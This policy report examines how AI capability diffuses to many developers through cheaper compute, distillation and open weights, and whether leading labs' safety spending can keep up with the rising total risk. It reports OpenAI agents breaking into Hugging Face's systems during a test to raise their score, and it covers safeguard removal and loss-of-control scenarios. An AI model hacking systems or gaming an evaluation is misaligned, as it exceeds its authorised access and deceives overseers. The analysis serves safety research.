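# The spread of AI capability to many developers and the concentration of safety investment

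## How AI capability spreads and what safety investment pays for

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The companies that can afford this also do most of the work on making such models safe, which includes studying how models go wrong, testing them before release and building protections against misuse. But other developers reach similar capability within months, many on much smaller budgets, and some publish their models for anyone to download. As a result, total safety effort could fall behind total risk even while the leading companies spend more on safety every year.

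A *frontier developer*, or *leader*, is a company whose models are among the most capable at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A *follower* is a developer that reaches a given level of capability some months after the leaders, and this delay is called the *lag*. Companies move between the two positions over time.

Developers also differ in how they let people use their models. A *closed model* stays on machines that its developer controls. Users reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests, and the developer can monitor that use, change the model or cut off a customer. The developer of an *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, publishes the weights, which are the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify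 the model. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers keep the training code and data private. Many followers publish weights, but a follower can also keep its model closed, and OpenAI, a leader, released two open-weight models in August 2025.

### Four routes

Capability spreads partly because the same training run gets cheaper. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Algorithms and training data improve much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power (*compute*) needed to train a model to a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold that reflects some poor data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025)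 also arrives at a median of about tenfold, but its individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and it describes its method as quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Given this spread, little more can be said with confidence than that the compute needed falls several-fold a year.

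Followers may not get all of that gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The big savings came from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they grew with scale. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the design it replaced at reaching an easy quality threshold and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If that holds for larger models, progress in algorithms has helped compute-rich developers more than small ones. This is uncertain, because the largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the conclusions about modern systems rest on a long extrapolation.

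Knowledge of methods also spreads through papers and people. Leading developers publish less than they once did, but news that something works can be enough to prompt others to try it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. After OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, several other developers had their own within months. Staff who change employers also take unwritten know-how with them, a pattern that *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes using earlier research on engineers and inventors.

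A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that access to one company's private information is about as helpful as seeing everything semi-public from two and a half months in the future. Company staff whom the researcher asked gave similar answers. Leading companies also learn from their followers by reading their papers and hiring their people.

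*Distillation*, a more direct form of copying, means training one model on the outputs of another. It costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples from its own R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 62.1%, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and that distilled models may look better on benchmarks than they are in general use. Leading developers object when rivals distil their closed models without permission.

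When a developer releases a model's weights, recipients don't need to train the model, only to have the hardware to run it. The lag for that capability drops to zero on the day of release. Bengio and colleagues stress that no one can undo a release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect, though no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

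The routes reinforce one another. After a single strong open-weight release, other developers can retrain the model, distil from it and, often, read a technical paper about it.

### Why capability can spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account of how cheaper training spreads AI capability. Its opening example is the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

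Their model has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute, and the hardware of the day turns the money into a number of operations, *b* = f_h(*i*). Algorithms then turn those operations into performance, *p* = f_a(*b*). Putting one inside the other gives

*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)) = f_c(*i*),

where f_c is what they call compute investment efficiency. Performance here means something measurable, such as a model's error on test data. A *capability* is a thing the model can do in the world, and in their illustration it arrives once performance passes some threshold. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so for the same investment next year's f_c(*i*) is higher than this year's.

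That fact has two consequences. Over time, a fixed level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can afford it. This is the *access effect*. A fixed budget also buys more performance over time, for the leaders as well as for other developers. This is the *performance effect*.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose efficiency improves tenfold a year and performance rises by 10 points for every tenfold rise in spending or efficiency. A leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower $100 million and a small laboratory $1 million. A dangerous ability, Capability X, appears once performance reaches 30 points.

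| | Price of Capability X | Leader's performance | Follower's performance | Small laboratory's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| After 1 year | $100 million | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| After 2 years | $10 million | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| After 3 years | $1 million | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The follower reaches Capability X after one year and the small laboratory after three, while the leader stays exactly 10 points above the follower. So the leaders can be as far ahead as ever even though everyone now has X. People who argue about diffusion sometimes treat one of these claims as a rebuttal of the other.

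Higher spending by the leader would raise its own capability but would not change when the follower reaches Capability X, which depends on the follower's budget and how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the leader in the example would be at about 45 points after one year instead of 40, but Capability X would still cost $100 million. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead of tenfold, the follower would need a little over two years to reach it.

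Data on real models fit this picture fairly well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At the frontier, greater compute accounted for 80–90% of performance differences, so better methods alone rarely put a poorer developer in the lead. Below the frontier, methods mattered a great deal. The compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell over the period by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included.

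Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model is too simple, and they relax several of its assumptions. In that model, every developer gets the same efficiency gains, but leaders' secrecy and in-house chips make this doubtful, as do the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Developers also have only the models they train themselves, whereas distillation and open weights let followers benefit from other developers' models. Finally, some tasks have a performance ceiling, which lets followers catch up. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so leaders have almost no room to improve on that task.

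Which column of the table matters depends on the danger. For misuse, it is mostly the price of X, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. The gap between leader and follower matters more for defence, where a stronger model might find and close a weakness before a weaker one can exploit it. Price also matters for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if the leaders correctly judge some kind of model to be uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, falling costs will keep increasing the number of others who could build one.

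### The falling cost of use

Besides training a model, someone has to pay to run it, and that price has dropped very quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

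The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after models first reach that level, at a rate equal to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition removes the premium. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that estimated declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

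The 13-fold figure measures the cost of using a model, so it doesn't belong in the table above. That cost affects how many people can use an ability and how often, while the cost of training determines who can build the model and therefore who controls it. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model, so OpenAI can still refuse to answer a question, however cheap answering it becomes. When an open-weight model gets cheaper to run, no company has that control over its use.

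### What safety investment buys

*Safety investment* means the money, staff and computing power used to make AI less dangerous. It goes toward four things, which differ most in whom they protect.

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended, to understand what happens inside them and to detect misbehavior. A published method can help every developer, including those who paid nothing for it, a benefit economists call a *spillover*. The benefit is only potential, because other developers still have to adopt the method and pay to apply it, and a method that relies on monitoring users through a closed service doesn't work on a model that people run on their own computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore lists some research specifically for open-weight models, such as making them reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities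 and tracing harmful models to their origin.

Testing before release checks whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help with a cyberattack, and whether it resists attempts to make it do so. This mainly protects people from the tested model, but it can also reduce the risk from other developers' models. Those developers can reuse the tests, and if a leader finds a dangerous ability today, governments know roughly what followers will have some months from now. Pilz and colleagues consider that interval very important, but it is useful only if the leader shares what it found.

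A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests, and add others to the service around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Leading developers now combine several safeguards, but according to Bengio and colleagues, attackers still get through at a high rate. Filters protect only the service they run on. Trained refusals remain in copies of the model's weights, but a motivated user can remove them by retraining the model on harmful examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand withstands such retraining better, by a factor of ten in one result that Bengio and colleagues cite, though it may also remove some useful knowledge. All of these safeguards cover only the models of the developer that pays for them and any models built from those,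 so a person whom one model refuses can try another.

The remaining kind of investment goes into society's defences. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, software makers can patch flaws, and health services can stockpile vaccines and medicines. These measures protect against harm from any model, regardless of who built it or which safeguards a user has removed. They are also the easiest to neglect. Bengio and colleagues note that because the benefits are spread so widely, each party has reason to invest too little, and AI developers bear only part of the losses when things go wrong.

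Economists call a shared good a *weakest-link good* if the party that contributes least sets its level, and a *best-shot good* if the party that contributes most does. Refusals are close to a weakest-link good when a would-be attacker can choose the laxest model. A technique that one laboratory finds and everybody can then use is a best-shot good. Adding up safety budgets doesn't distinguish between the two.

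It is sensible to judge a release by its *marginal risk*, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a long series of releases, each adding a little risk, can add a lot in total.

Suppose, in another invented example, that five leading developers each spend 10 units on safety. Later, each spends 20, and twenty followers spending 1 unit each have reached the capability the leaders started with. Total spending has risen from 50 to 120 units, but spending per capable developer has fallen from 10 to 4.8. If every unit protects only the payer's own models, most of the models that now have this capability get a tenth of the protection the first ones had. If half of the leaders' 100 units instead goes into published research that followers adopt and into defences for society, those 50 units help guard against every model,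 including the followers', and the lower average matters much less.

The question is therefore whether safety effort can grow at the leading developers and still fall relative to the total risk from all models capable of serious harm, open or closed, from leaders and followers alike. Safety effort here means all the work that bears on a model's safety, whether its own developer paid for it or it spilled over from someone else.

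## The view that safety spending cannot keep up with many developers

One answer to this question is that safety effort will fall behind total risk, and that bigger budgets at the leading developers won't prevent it. The argument has five steps:

1. Within months of a leader's reaching some ability, many other developers reach it too. Once one of them publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has the ability as well.
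2. A safeguard protects only the models and services of the developer that pays for it, and users of an open-weight model can remove it.
3. Every newly capable developer therefore adds some risk that the leaders' safeguards cannot reduce.
4. The number of capable developers keeps growing.
5. So total risk keeps growing, even if the leaders spend more on safety every year.

### Who holds which part

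Much of the evidence that capability spreads quickly comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent open-weight models are about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Bengio and colleagues put the general gap between the best open and closed models at less than a year. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the researcher Stephen Casper recalled that in December 2024 "frontier AI" usually meant a few closed models from a few companies.

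AISI also holds that safeguards don't spread along with capability, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over access, and monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users depend on that control. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* divides current practice into five measures: filtering the training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, access control and testing before release. Only the first two affect the weights, so only those two can remain in place when someone downloads the model.

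Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Papadatos was discussing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is a few months behind the leaders and refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's test. If Papadatos is right, a slightly weaker model without working safeguards can be more dangerous than the strongest model with good ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, starts from the same two points about capability and safeguards.

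Bengio and colleagues come closest to claiming that total risk grows. They warn that many small additions to risk can add up to a large one. They also observe that effective safeguards can exist without ensuring safety, because developers differ in whether and how they adopt them.

None of these sources makes the whole argument. Papadatos concludes that the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities, which is a claim about releases rather than budgets. AISI's analysis covers only cyber capabilities and doesn't discuss spending. AISI also thinks several strategies could meaningfully reduce the risk from open-weight models, especially in combination, which is a more hopeful conclusion than the argument's. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and don't weigh the leaders' safety budgets against total risk.

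The closest thing to a full statement of this view is *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026), a short and little-noticed post on the forum LessWrong. It compares a figure for Anthropic's safety work, 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development, with the spread of dangerous models. Mcmurchie accepts that this work compounds and that today's safeguards are far better than those of GPT-4's time, but says that new safeguards don't protect models already in circulation. Mcmurchie expects that some years from now, people will easily get past the protections of a current model or its open-weight equivalent, and that help with a biological weapon will be as deadly then as now. With millions or billions of people able to try, Mcmurchie argues, an unlikely disaster becomes inevitable. Mcmurchie admits that the post's list of possible disasters is guesswork and doesn't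 estimate how likely any of them is.

The last step does not follow from the first four. Leaders can also fund published research and defences such as the screening of DNA orders, which reduce the risk from models they don't control. The argument therefore also needs the premise that these shared benefits are too small, or come too slowly, to offset the risk that newcomers add.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies do too little safety research because its costs are fixed and upfront, while much of the benefit goes to others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes a similar point about modelling how losses from many AI systems could accumulate. Everyone would benefit from this research, but no firm has enough reason to fund it alone. These arguments explain why firms would spend less on shared safety than would be best for everyone, but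 what they do spend could still be enough to offset the risks added by new developers.

### Three ways in which contributions combine

How much a leader's spending can achieve depends on how the efforts of different developers combine. Economists call something a *public good* if people benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay, and protection from AI disasters is largely of this kind. The traditional assumption was that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible and matter in practice. If x_1, x_2, …, x_n are the contributions and X is the amount that everybody gets, the three main rules are:

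- **Sum:** X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n
- **Weakest link:** X = min(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)
- **Best shot:** X = max(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of the city's one wall depends on the builders' total work, the sum rule holds. If the wall varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, the weakest-link rule holds. If there are several walls, only the highest matters.

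In the invented budgets from earlier, five leaders go from 10 units each to 20, and twenty followers arrive with 1 unit each. This example shows how much depends on the rule.

| Rule | Protection at first | Protection later |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50 | 120 |
| Weakest link | 10 | 1 |
| Best shot | 10 | 20 |

Spending is the same in every row, but the world's protection at least doubles under two of the rules and falls by nine-tenths under the weakest-link rule. The pessimistic view is right only if the weakest-link rule, or something close to it, holds for the dangers that matter most.

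Hirshleifer's main result seems at first to count against that view. People's tendency to contribute too little is milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule, because people gain from free riding, or leaving the work to others, only when someone else's contribution can replace their own. Under the weakest-link rule it can't, so anyone who shirks lowers their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the prediction in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and report strong confirmation under all three rules.

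But this comfort depends on the contributors' having similar reasons to contribute, and Varian works out what happens when they don't. In Varian's model, agent i gains v_i if a shared system works and pays c_i for each unit of effort. The system works with probability P(X), which rises with X but with diminishing returns. An agent who can raise X goes on adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, that is, until

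v_i P′(X) = c_i.

Agents with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, v_i/c_i, therefore want a higher X. Under the sum rule, the agent with the highest ratio makes all the effort and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the agent with the lowest ratio sets the level for everybody, and nobody gains by doing more than that agent.

If agents differ in how much effort costs them, adding more raises both the chance of including one with very low costs and the chance of including one with very high costs. Systems therefore become more reliable as numbers grow under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. If all the agents are identical, adding more does not change reliability under either rule. Applied to AI, this means that a large number of developers is dangerous mainly because it is likely to include some that have little reason to be careful.

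Trout describes "judgment-proof" firms, which don't have enough assets to pay for the damage they could cause and so have less to lose from causing it. A small developer is more likely than Google to fit this description.

Most real situations fall somewhere between the pure rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives a formula for the cases between sum and weakest link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and add them up with weights:

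X = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

If every weight is 1, this is the sum rule. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. If the weights decline gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, a careless developer does more damage than a careful one can repair, but the careful one's effort still helps. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls such goods "weaker-link".

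### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Misuse is closest to the weakest-link rule, because a determined attacker will look for the laxest model that can do the job. As capability spreads, more models can do the job, and the weakest safeguards among them can only stay the same or get weaker.

Still, many would-be attackers use whatever model they already have, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to strip safeguards from an open-weight model. Refusals by popular services stop some of these people. Misuse by amateurs is therefore better described as weaker-link, and misuse by determined groups as very nearly weakest-link.

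Accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records by mistake, are different because nobody is searching for the worst model. The total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each developer's accidents. This resembles Hirshleifer's sum rule, in which one builder's extra bricks on the single wall can make up for another's laziness. But a leader that tests its own model more thoroughly prevents accidents with that model only, so it can reduce the total by no more than its own share.

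Developers have some reason to care about one another's accidents. Trout expects that an AI counterpart of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant, would damage the reputation of the entire industry. That risk might persuade leading developers to help less advanced ones with safety, even without a legal duty.

Loss of control means that nobody can stop a misaligned AI system. If one such system could do irreversible damage wherever it was built, preventing that is a weakest-link problem, because every developer has to succeed and each has what Hirshleifer calls a veto over the result. Finding a reliable way to keep AI under control is a best-shot problem, because it only has to be found once. Spending by the leaders could therefore solve the scientific problem and still leave the world exposed, if some developer doesn't apply the solution or can't afford to.

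How serious this problem is depends on which models can escape control. If only the strongest can, most of the developers following the leaders don't matter until their models reach the same level. By then the leaders may have found a solution and developed better defences, but they may not have.

### A worked example

The argument can also be put in terms of probabilities. Let r_i be the chance that developer i's models cause a catastrophe of some specified kind in a given year. The chance that they don't is 1 − r_i. If the developers' failures are independent of one another, the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe is the product of all these terms, and the chance of at least one is

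P = 1 − Π(1 − r_i).

When the individual risks are small, P is only a little less than their sum.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there are three leaders, each with a risk of 0.2% a year. The total is 1 − 0.998³, or about 0.6%. The leaders then spend much more on safety and halve their risk to 0.1% each, which by itself would bring the total down to 0.3%. Meanwhile ten followers reach the same capability. They have spent less on safety, and each has a risk of 0.5%. The total is now

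P = 1 − (0.999³ × 0.995¹⁰) ≈ 5.2%.

Total risk has risen more than eightfold, from 0.6% to 5.2% a year, even though every leader has become safer. If the leaders reduced their own risk to zero, the total would still be 4.9% a year. At constant rates, the risk over a decade has risen from about 6% to about 41%.

The total would have stayed at 0.6% only if each follower had a risk of about 0.03%, less than a third of the leaders' risk after their improvements. Keeping the total constant therefore requires safety standards to rise as the number of developers grows.

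Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that followers are riskier than leaders. Some evidence about safeguards supports that assumption. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of safeguards against biological misuse in which one leading system took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. But AISI adds that such progress isn't universal, and that safeguards' effectiveness varies hugely with the provider, the type of request and whether the weights are open. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous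 agents.

None of this shows that a follower's risk is two and a half times a leader's original risk, as in the example. Followers' models are usually weaker than the leaders' latest ones and often have fewer users, both of which could lower their risk. The example also holds each developer's risk fixed, although competition might raise it.

### Changing the assumptions

The total changes a great deal with the assumptions about followers:

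| Leaders | Followers | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.2% | None | 0.6% |
| Three at 0.1% | Ten at 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Three at zero | Ten at 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Three at 0.1% | Ten at 0.1%, because they inherit safety work | 1.3% |
| Three at 0.1% | Ten that count as one, at 0.5% | 0.8% |

Suppose first that followers inherit the leaders' safety work, perhaps by using published methods, building on a model with filtered training data, or copying the leaders' tests. If this lowers each follower's risk to 0.1%, the total is about 1.3%, three-quarters less than in the original example. The argument is therefore weak wherever safety spreads about as easily as capability. The leaders' spending also reduces risk much more in this case. If they pay for research that halves everyone's risk again, to 0.05%, the total returns to about 0.6% despite the ten extra developers.

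Followers sometimes take precautions too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai decided to delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. In the meantime, it gave access only to selected security partners. Such a delay gives defenders a little time, but it lowers the long-run risk only to the extent that the new protections withstand attempts to remove them.

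Suppose instead that the risk is all misuse, and that the ten followers' models are interchangeable to an attacker. An attacker who can already get help from one of them gains almost nothing from the other nine, so the ten count as a single source of risk at 0.5%. Adding the leaders' 0.3% brings the total to about 0.8%. The leaders' risk is counted separately on the assumption that their newer models can do things the followers' models can't.

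This undermines the step from more developers to more risk, because once one lax developer has arrived, the number of others hardly matters. It also means that persuading nine of the ten followers to adopt strong safeguards would leave the 0.5% unchanged. The total is still above the original 0.6%, even though the leaders have halved their own risk. The claim that the leaders' safeguards can't remove the risk from others' models therefore still holds, but the claim that this risk multiplies with the number of developers doesn't.

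Real attackers probably fall between these cases. Models differ in price, the languages they handle well and the hardware they need, so a second or third lax model might reach some people the first did not.

A similar correction can apply to accidents, which depend on how much people use a model. Ten followers might share a small part of the market. If they have as many users between them as one leader, and their models are five times as accident-prone per user as the leaders' improved ones, together they contribute 0.5%, or 0.05% each. The total is again about 0.8%. In this case, risk should be measured by how much use each model gets and how safe it is per use, rather than by the number of developers.

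The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when followers copy from one another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites a warning that AI agents that share components could share weaknesses. Among papers linking the two fields, it found only six on this sort of collective risk.

However the failures are related, P can't be lower than the largest single risk or higher than the sum of all the risks. In the main example, that range is 0.5% to 5.3%. If failures are independent, P is 5.2%, almost at the top. If all ten followers built on the same flawed base model and tended to fail together, P could be far lower because the failures would cluster in fewer years, but the expected number of failures would still be 0.053 a year. A year with ten catastrophes counts the same toward P as a year with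 one, so a lower P wouldn't necessarily mean a safer world.

The last variation changes what the leaders spend their safety money on. With leaders again at 0.2% and followers at 0.5%, the total risk is about 5.5%. If the leaders spend everything on their own models and eliminate the risk from them, the total falls to 4.9%. A shared defence that reduced the risk from every developer's models by 11% would lower the total by about as much. Total safety spending could be the same in both cases, but the leaders' own models would look far safer in the first.

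Who does the spending matters just as much. Halving the risk at one follower lowers the sum of the risks by 0.25 percentage points, nearly as much as the 0.3 points from halving it at all three leaders. It may also be cheaper, if the follower hasn't yet taken the easy precautions. But if the ten followers are interchangeable to attackers, spending at one achieves nothing until the other nine improve too.

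Varian's analysis of liability leads to different remedies in these situations. When safety depends on the parties' total effort, the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should bear its cost. When safety depends on the weakest link, making one party pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right level of effort. Courts then have to set a standard of due care and make those who fall short of it pay for the damage. For AI misuse, that would mean a minimum standard for every developer with models capable enough to be dangerous, including those whose safety budgets are a tiny fraction of a leading developer's.

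## The view that the leading labs' spending counts most

A minimum standard for small developers would matter less if the leaders had already dealt with each danger by the time anyone else's models could pose it. That hope lies behind a second view, on which safety money does the most good at the frontier even if dozens of other developers later reach the same capability. The argument has three steps:

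1. New dangers appear first in the most capable models, so the companies that build those models have to find and fix them first.
2. A safety method that works can serve everyone once somebody has found it.
3. The months before followers catch up give society time to prepare.

The three steps come from different people, several of whom agree with the pessimists that capability will spread but are more hopeful about what can happen before it does.

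### Danger appears first at the frontier

The first step in the argument follows from the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues reason that if the biggest spenders keep reaching new levels of performance first, they will usually also be the first to encounter new dangerous abilities.

The discovery of unknown software flaws fits this view well. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the first such discovery by an AI model came from Google's Project Zero in 2024, and for most of 2025 the reported numbers stayed in single or double digits. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500 flaws in open-source software. Anthropic then reported that Mythos, its next major advance, had found thousands of serious ones.

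Misaligned behaviour is a more alarming example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also thinks only recent models are advanced enough to teach researchers much about such behaviour. Slowing down to study it in 2023, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

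Pilz and colleagues allow for two exceptions. Some dangers may first arise in small, specialised models. AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A leading developer may also miss a dangerous ability when testing its own model, and outsiders, some of them malicious, may discover it after release, before the developer does.

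### Methods that others can adopt

The second step treats safety research as a best-shot good. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which one company publishes its safety methods, others adopt them, and competition for staff and customers pushes rivals to be equally careful. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He concedes that a leading company can influence others more but also speeds up the whole field.

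Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for advanced AI, puts more weight on the cost of safety measures. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that a leading lab should make these measures so cheap that competitors lose little by copying them. Two of his examples have spread through the industry: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

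But as Karnofsky acknowledges, some people think these methods spread because they made models more useful. If so, their success is weak evidence that measures that only make models safer would spread too. A better test would be something like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder to trick a model into giving help it is meant to refuse. Karnofsky says it took a good deal of effort to make these work at all, and more to make them cheap and practical enough for others to adopt.

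Both men have a stake in the argument. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Karnofsky works there and is married to its president, which he discloses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What to do with the head start

Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the most advanced ones. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) offers this preparation as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely.

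Toner's case depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns only the most advanced systems, which few companies can afford to build. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid. Restricting that ability gets harder every year as it becomes cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion.

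So Toner would use the buffer to make society harder to harm. Operators of critical infrastructure could learn what attacks to expect, and software companies could build the newest models' abilities into common security tools before attackers have similar models. Against biological threats, governments could screen DNA orders, fund vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these measures as illustrations. Modestly delaying wide access or forecasting dangers earlier can also lengthen the buffer. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun.

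*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts adaptation measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The company can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence) and plant false documents so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation partly because controlling the models becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, a premise they share with the pessimists.

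OpenAI's action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) also says that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide, and that democracies should turn their temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. Its main proposal is to give vetted defenders more capable and less restricted models, with stricter vetting for more powerful ones. Companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers, would get access early, and small hospitals and water utilities would get help through intermediaries. OpenAI also plans to share threat information with governments and rival laboratories, guard its models against theft and distillation, monitor how customers use them, and help ordinary people recognise scams.

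*The Defender's Window* (August 2026), by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gives organisations ten steps for defending their systems, starting with getting management's support and giving the security team an AI agent. It recommends having the agent examine the most exposed systems first, work through the backlog of known flaws, check new code, and write and test repairs, while people review important changes. It also recommends gradually automating the sorting of security alerts and preparing to investigate break-ins. As a demonstration, Brockman had ChatGPT inspect his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then fixed them in an hour.

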